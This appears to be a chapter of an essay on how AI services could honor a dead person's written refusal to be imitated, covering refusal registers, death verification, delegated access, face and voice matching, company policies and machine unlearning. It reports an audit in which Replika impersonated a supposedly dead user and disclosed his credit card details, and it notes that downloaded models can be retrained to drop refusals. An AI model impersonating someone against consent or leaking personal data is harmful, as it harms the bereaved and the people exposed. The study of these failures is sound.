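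Researchers mostly need access to data and rarely need a convincing imitation. Bartholomew compares AI research on the dead to medicine's long use of corpses. Medical schools have used unclaimed bodies as well as donated ones, but few people today would defend dissecting someone who had refused in writing. A historian can search a dead woman's letters, count her words and quote her without making a program that talks as her, so a ban on imitation doesn't affect that work. If she also forbade anyone to put her letters into an AI system, that would restrict the historian's work and could keep her out of studies that would harm nobody. The ban on AI use should end sooner than the ban on imitation, perhaps when the people she wrote to have died, because searching her letters could then expose hardly anyone still alive.

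## How AI systems find, check and carry out an instruction

Suppose the woman wrote a clear refusal, dated it, gave her reason and named her sister to speak for her. Her partner then uploads ten years of messages to a chatbot service she had never heard of. To stop him, the company's software has to find her refusal, match it to his file and act on it before the processing starts. Some of the tools for this exist, but nobody has connected them.

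### Recording a refusal that software can read

Debra Bassett, who researches digital afterlives, proposed a "digital do not reanimate" order that people could add to their wills. It is modeled on the do-not-resuscitate order, which tells hospital staff not to attempt CPR. The medical order covers one procedure, a doctor signs it, and it goes into the chart of a patient the staff have already identified. A will sits in a drawer or a lawyer's office, where no chatbot company looks. Bassett's order gives the wish a recognizable name, but someone still has to deliver it to the companies.

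Danny Snow, a doctoral researcher at University College Dublin, and his co-author Barry designed a data donor card. According to the ADAPT Centre's *Preserving Your Digital Legacy*, the card lets people specify which types of data they would share after death, and under what circumstances. Dublin Inquirer's *What do you want to happen to your data when you die?* describes it as bright yellow, with a space for a signature and statements that mirror those on the British organ donor card. The card has no legal effect. Snow uses it to get people talking about what they would want if such cards were real.

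Snow and Barry also surveyed 165 people in Dublin in 2023. Van Kempen and colleagues report that most thought personal data stays personal after death. People were generally happy to share health data but wary of sharing their search histories, because others might misrepresent them when they could no longer answer. An AI persona makes that worry stronger, so a usable card would need to ask about imitation separately, since someone who donates her scans has not agreed to a chatbot that imitates her.

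A company can't look up an instruction that a dead woman left only on a card in her purse. Shaw, Gross and Erren (2016), in *Data donation after death*, had already paired a donation card for medical data with a registry. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey, in *Governing ghostbots*, apply a similar idea to refusals. They want a "do not bot me" clause in a will or platform setting to be binding unless there is evidence of a contrary public interest. Any company commissioned to make a bot would have to search a register of these clauses first, and could face civil or even criminal penalties for ignoring one. Of all these designs, only the register could make the woman's refusal available to a service she had never heard of.

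Current practice is far from this. The Digital Legacy Association's *Document your Digital & Social Media Will for free* offers a spreadsheet that people can fill in and save, and describes the result as a non-binding statement of preferences. Her sister could read it, but no chatbot service would know it existed.

A register entry for the woman might look like this.

| Field | Her entry | What goes wrong without it |
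|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, date of birth, phone numbers and email addresses, with the years she used them | The upload matches nobody, or the wrong person |
| Refused uses | Generating text, voice or video as her | Software has to guess what "AI version" means |
| Allowed uses | Searching and replaying what she really wrote or recorded | The search tool goes the way of the chatbot |
| Reason | "I don't want him hearing things I never said" | Nobody can judge a product she didn't foresee |
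| Contacts | Her sister, then a friend | The company has only the customer to ask |
| Date and proof of identity | March 2026, passport checked | A forged or outdated entry looks the same as a real one |

Most companies would probably ignore a register of refusals, even a well-designed one, unless the law required them to check it. From about 2010, web browsers could send a "Do Not Track" signal to say that the user didn't want websites to track them. The signal was simple and many people switched it on, but most sites ignored it because no law made them comply, and the standards group working on it ended its work in 2019. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, has had more effect in California, where the law requires businesses to respect it.

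The political scientist Carl Öhman has a broader objection. He told the Dublin Inquirer that donor cards aren't a bad idea, but that they encourage people to treat privacy as a matter of individual preference when most people don't much care about their own data. He is more concerned with what happens to a whole generation's data. His objection matters less for refusals, since the woman's wish is about her. But he is right that a register would record the wishes of only the few who signed it. If take-up matched the 6 percent for account settings in Israel, it would contain nothing about most of the dead.

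### Learning of the death

A company has no standard way to confirm that someone has died. Flanagan and colleagues describe MOSIP, an open-source platform on which governments can build national identity systems. It can take declarations of death from the civil registry and let approved companies check them, but it doesn't handle accounts or inheritance. Official death records can also be wrong or missing. People fake deaths, families fail to report them, and missing people whom courts have declared dead sometimes turn up alive. The US Social Security Administration says that fewer than a third of one percent of the death reports it receives are mistaken, which could still mean that several thousand living people are reported dead each year.

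Summer of Protocols' *Good Death* points out that in a digital system, somebody has to decide that a user has died. A platform can make that decision, but nobody has the authority to make it in a peer-to-peer network, where users' computers connect directly to one another.

A company can honor the woman's entry refusing a chatbot without knowing whether she has died, because it shouldn't build one against her will while she is alive either. Proof of death matters for permissions that begin at death, and above all for orders to delete. If the company wrongly refuses an upload, the partner can come back with better evidence, but a living person may never recover photographs that a company has erased.

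Harbinja, Edwards and McVey suggest that a platform could start deletion automatically once it receives proof of death, so that no relative or administrator could override the dead person's wish. But then a relative or administrator who noticed that the person was still alive couldn't stop the deletion either. A waiting period with several warnings would reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit. Platforms would also need to recognize foreign death certificates electronically, and no formal system for that exists.

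### Confirming who wrote it

Anyone who dislikes a replica of a dead person has a motive to forge that person's refusal. Michael Bommer wanted a replica of himself, but a resentful relative could have registered an objection in his name. Checking identity at registration, as banks do when someone opens an account, would prevent most of these forgeries.

A letter that turns up after the death is harder to verify, because its writer can't confirm it and image software can imitate handwriting. The company could pause processing of the messages while it asks the sister how she found the letter and the partner whether he disputes it. If he agrees that the letter is real, the company doesn't need to hire a handwriting expert.

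Forged withdrawals are probably the greater danger. Flanagan and colleagues warn that abusive partners may demand passwords and force victims to give them access to accounts. A man who knows the woman's passcode could log in to the register and cancel her refusal while she is in the hospital, or a week after her funeral. The register should therefore tell her sister about any change, wait some weeks before applying it, and accept no changes once it has a record of the death.

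### Acting as her and acting on her behalf

After the funeral, the sister has to deal with companies. If she has the woman's passwords, she can log in and close the accounts herself, but to the companies it will look as if the dead woman did it. Flanagan and colleagues call this impersonation and object that it hides who did what. They cite a June 2025 Axios report that the social media account of Gerry Connolly, a congressman who had died the month before, had promoted a candidate for his seat. Whoever wrote the post may have had good reason to think he would have approved, but it appeared under his name.

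The alternative is to act on the woman's behalf, with the company able to see that the sister is a separate person with limited powers. Flanagan and colleagues point to an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, as a technical starting point. A token is a digital pass that one program shows another in place of a password. Under this standard, a program can trade one pass for another with narrower powers, and the new pass can name both the account's owner and the person acting for her. For the sister, it might work as follows:

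1. She proves her identity and her appointment to a service that handles digital estates.
2. The service confirms the death and issues her a pass. It names the dead woman as the owner and the sister as the one acting, allows her to present the refusal and request deletion, and expires after 30 days.
3. The sister's request goes to the email company with the pass attached.
4. The company allows the deletion request but would block an attempt to read the messages. Its log records that the sister acted, and on whose authority.

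With a password, nothing in step 4 would work, because the company would have no way to tell the sisters apart.

Apple's Legacy Contact comes close to this, since it gives the contact a separate key to only some of the data. Most platforms still rely on shared passwords or emailed documents, and the industry hasn't agreed on how to express a power that starts at death, ends after a year or passes to a successor. A working group at the OpenID Foundation is writing a specification for delegated authority that would cover AI agents as well as people. The specification could help the sister a lot. Shi and DiFranzo's audit found little public information about objections at 82 of 93 services, and an agent carrying proof of her authority could at least write to all of them.

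The estate service that Flanagan and colleagues propose has two weaknesses for this purpose. It would let each company decide what an appointed person may do, including impersonating the owner in some cases. It would also reach only companies where the owner had registered an account. The woman was never a customer of her partner's chatbot service, so the chatbot service would have to look for her refusal itself. A searchable register still matters for that reason.

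The same distinction applies to software that keeps running after its owner dies. An email agent that keeps replying in a dead professional's name acts as her. If it signed its messages as the estate's automated assistant, clients would know whom they were dealing with, and the executor could take responsibility for what it wrote.

### Matching the refusal to an upload

Identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses are the best way to connect a file of text messages with a register entry, but some export tools replace the number with whatever name the partner saved. Phone companies also reassign numbers, in the United States after as little as 45 days, so the register has to record when the woman used hers. Otherwise it could block messages from a stranger who got the number later.

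A register also shouldn't hand out a list of phone numbers, even in hashed form. A hash, the usual protection, is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a number and normally very hard to reverse. But there are only about ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a computer can hash every one and compare the results with the list. It would be safer for companies to send each query to the register, which could limit how many they make.

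AI systems can also match people by face or voice. In October 2025, YouTube began rolling out a tool that lets creators verify their identity with a selfie video, then shows them AI-made videos that seem to use their face so they can request removal. The voice company ElevenLabs tries to stop customers from cloning a set of "no-go voices", mostly those of prominent politicians. Either technique could work from a register if people recorded a sample of their face or voice while alive.

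Longer lists produce more false matches. Suppose a register holds a million faces and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The software compares each uploaded photograph with every face, so the chance of matching someone by accident is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. If the company first narrows the list to the 300 entries with the right first name and approximate age, the chance drops to about 0.03 percent. A stricter threshold would also reduce false matches, but it would miss more genuine ones, especially in old or blurred photographs.

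Some voice cloning services use a simpler safeguard. They ask the person whose voice they are copying to read out a sentence chosen at that moment. A company that always required this check would also make no new clones of dead people, because they can't read the sentence. In March 2025 the American organization Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning companies and found that four had no effective technical check on consent. At most, those four required customers to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice.

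These checks do not recognize a person from her writing, and a check can itself violate an instruction. If a woman wrote that nobody may feed her messages to an AI system, a company would break that rule by running them through a language model to find out whose they were. The company should compare identifiers first, preferably on the customer's own device.

The easiest check is to ask on the upload form whether the dead person left any instructions about AI. A dishonest customer will lie, but a partner who hasn't opened a letter the person left might go and look.

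### Declining to imitate the dead

A company can train a model to decline requests for imitation, add a rule to the standing instructions it receives in every conversation, or run a separate filter on its inputs and outputs. Filtering by name is the crudest of these methods. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. There are many David Mayers, and a register that matched names alone would block mentions of all of them if one had refused imitation. It would also miss a partner who asked for an imitation without typing the name.

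In a small audit, van Kempen and colleagues tested how two chatbots respond to requests about dead users. They set up six accounts, three with ChatGPT and three with the companion app Replika, and in each one gave the chatbot invented personal details, including a name, age, hobbies and credit card number. A day later they asked questions such as how the chatbot would verify a death and whether they could transfer the account to their children. They also claimed that the account belonged to a friend who had died, asked for his age and card number, and asked the chatbot to pretend to be him to make them feel better.

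ChatGPT declined to impersonate the friend or disclose his details. Replika agreed to impersonate him and revealed personal and financial information. However, ChatGPT's answers indicated that someone with access to the account could have its history deleted without proving that the user had died. Replika's answers indicated that it had no automatic deletion after a user's death and no reliable way to verify the death.

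Six accounts and one wording per question are too few to establish how either product usually behaves, and a chatbot may be wrong about its company's procedures. The researchers also never told the chatbots that the friend had refused to be imitated. ChatGPT declined to imitate the friend without knowing what the friend had wanted, so it might also have declined to imitate a man like Bommer, who wanted this. Either system might have answered differently if a user had pasted in old messages and asked for a reply in the same style.

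### Jennifer Crecente on Character.AI

Jennifer Crecente was 18 when a former boyfriend murdered her in Texas in 2006. In October 2024 her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared online. It led him to a Character.AI chatbot that a user had created with her name and yearbook photograph, without asking the family. The profile described her as a journalist, possibly because the user confused her with her uncle Brian, who writes about video games. The page showed that people had already started dozens of chats. After Brian Crecente complained publicly, the company removed the bot and said it broke the rules against impersonation.

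Character.AI already had a suitable rule but applied it only after a father's search alert and public complaint. A name check would have been easy here, because Jennifer's name is well known through the charity against teen dating violence that her father founded in her memory. Van Kempen and colleagues add that the platform often acts slowly on copyright complaints and that unauthorized bots persist. Removal on notice also doesn't work for a bot that only its user can see. Drew Crecente found this one only because it was public, and the partner's chatbot would never trigger an alert.

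### OpenAI's rules for Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, at the end of September 2025. Living people could appear in other users' videos only if they had recorded themselves and given permission. But OpenAI let users generate "historical figures" without anyone's permission, and clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and other dead celebrities soon spread, some of them crude or racist.

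In early October OpenAI said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likeness, but it didn't define "recently". On October 16, after King's estate complained, OpenAI paused videos of him and said the estates of historical figures could opt out. The company acknowledged free speech interests in depicting such people but thought families should ultimately have control. In March 2026 it announced that it was closing the Sora app, so the policy never became settled practice.

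These rules protected the dead less than the living, because a living person had to agree before their likeness was used, while a dead celebrity's could be used unless an estate objected. The dead person's own wishes also had no effect under these rules. A star who had refused could still be depicted if the estate stayed silent, and a star with no active estate had nobody to opt out for them.

### What published rules say

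The large companies' published rules mostly concern deception. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI is unusual in mentioning the dead. It forbids deceiving people by impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without disclosure. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic, but don't specify who can consent for someone who has died. Neither rule clearly covers the partner, because he knows he is talking to software. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic relies more on judgment than on fixed rules and asks the model to consider people outside the conversation. A model that followed it would still have to decide how much weight to give a dead woman's refusal.

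Companies could improve any of these policies by adding that they won't knowingly imitate anyone, alive or dead, who refused permission, even if the imitation wouldn't fool anyone.

### Removing a person from a trained model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model after training. Retraining the whole model without the woman's messages would be the sure way to do this, but it costs too much to do for one person.

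Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) split the training data into parts, train a model on each and combine the models' answers, so deleting data from one part requires retraining only that part's model. This works poorly for large language models because they do best when one model learns from all the data.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. Ordinary training reduces the model's errors in predicting text. The simplest form of unlearning increases them for the text to forget while keeping them low elsewhere. In symbols, it minimizes

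*L* = λ*K* − *F*

where *F* is the average error on her messages, *K* is the average error on a sample of text worth keeping, and λ sets how much the second matters. *F* has no upper limit, so the process can keep lowering *L* by making the model worse and worse at her text, until it produces nonsense on other subjects too. Later methods limit how far *F* can push.

Forgetting would succeed if nobody could tell the model from one that was never trained on her messages. TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in 2024, tests this with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers train a model on all of them, make it forget some, and compare its answers with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten authors. They also check that it can still answer other questions. RWKU, also from 2024, uses 200 famous real people and includes trick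 prompts meant to bring the forgotten knowledge back.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that a good score on an unlearning test can be misleading. They tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities and found that the models retained about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, as companies often do to save money, the share rose to 83 percent. The methods had apparently changed the numbers so little that rounding reversed much of the change.

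More demanding methods work better. Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a partly scrambled copy of a model to reproduce the answers of a model that had been through unlearning. In small-scale tests, the result resisted attempts to restore the lost knowledge about as well as a fully retrained model, and training it took 60 to 80 percent of the computing that full retraining needs. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data before training, and their models withstood long attempts to teach them that material. The study was about a topic, not a person, but it supports a policy of never training shared models on uploads about the dead.

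How much this matters depends on the model. If the woman sent 100,000 messages of about 15 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they total 1.5 million tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so her messages would make up one ten-millionth of a training set that size, and little of her would be recognizable in the result. If a small company trains a model further on uploads from a few thousand customers, each customer's data has far more influence. The benchmarks also mostly test facts, and nobody has a comparably clear test for whether a model can still imitate someone's way of writing.

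The sister couldn't check any of it from outside, because a model that no longer retains information about the woman may give the same answers as one that only filters her name.

### Retiring a deadbot

If the sister finds the refusal six months after the partner built his chatbot, the company should stop using the messages for anything new, return his files, and delete everything it built from them for his chatbot, including backup copies.

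The partner may experience this as another loss. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, says that retiring an AI ghost would not be a second death if the ghost isn't a person, but that someone who deletes one might feel like a murderer. Knowing the end date in advance may help. Flanagan and colleagues think Joshua Barbeau said goodbye to his simulation of Jessica Pereira only because the bot had a strict time limit.

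A short notice period seems defensible because a few more days would add little to a breach that already includes six months of conversations, and cutting off a grieving man without warning could hurt him badly. Sending him a farewell message in her voice does not seem defensible, because the company would be making up her words.

### Keeping a log

The company should log what it received and when, which version of the instruction it applied, what it decided and who took part. The log doesn't need to contain any messages. The sister could use it to show a regulator that the company had ignored the register, or the company could use it to show that it had checked the register and found nothing.

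Logs can also expose the partner. If the register alerts the sister whenever somebody uploads the woman's messages, she learns that he tried to talk to the dead woman at two in the morning. It would be better for the company to refuse without alerting the sister, and to contact her only if he disputes the refusal. But then the sister couldn't tell if a company never checked the register, so a regulator would have to test companies with dummy entries.

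### What nobody can enforce

Everything described so far depends on a company standing between the partner and the model, but he can run a model himself. Several developers, including Meta and some Chinese companies, have released capable models that anyone can download and run on a good home computer. The terms for Meta's Llama models forbid impersonating another person without consent or legal right, but Meta can't see how he uses a model on his own computer. If a downloaded model refuses to impersonate the dead person, he can retrain it or download another. This used to take technical skill, but an AI coding agent can now probably set it up for him in an evening.

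Refusals also have little force against services in countries that don't recognize them, or companies that falsely claim to have deleted a file. Terry Pratchett avoided this problem by having a steamroller crush the hard disk that held his unfinished novels. Destroying a disk works when it holds the only copy, but the woman's messages were on her partner's phone as soon as she sent them.

Partial enforcement is still useful because many grieving people who would try a service like the five-dollar website Barbeau used would never build their own. If a system refuses an upload, a partner who didn't know about the letter learns that it exists. Public bots are easier to remove than private ones because a website or app store can take them down whichever model they use.

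### When a user mentions the refusal

An AI system needs no register, death check or identity matching when the user tells it about the instruction, the death and who the person was. For example, a man tells a general-purpose assistant that his partner died in the spring, that she left a note forbidding any AI version of her, and that he only wants to hear her say good night. Then he pastes in some of her messages.

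The assistant should decline to write as her and explain why in a sentence or two, without lecturing. It can offer to find the good-night messages she really sent, listen while he talks about her, or help him write to her. If she also forbade anyone to put her messages into an AI system, the assistant shouldn't search them and should suggest that he look through them himself. If he isn't sure what her note covered, the assistant can ask him what the note said.

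The assistant shouldn't treat every bereaved user with suspicion. A daughter who wants a funeral poem in her mother's voice, and mentions no objection, doesn't need to provide evidence of consent. Nor should the assistant contact the sister. If it remembers earlier conversations and the man asks again next week without mentioning the note, it should still take the note into account, because he has given it no reason to think anything has changed.

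One objection is that this penalizes honesty, because a man who mentions the note is refused while one who keeps quiet gets his good night. Some users will learn to keep quiet, and the assistant can't prevent it. But a man who brings up the note when he could have left it out is quite possibly unsure whether he should be doing this, and an assistant that plays her anyway decides that for him.
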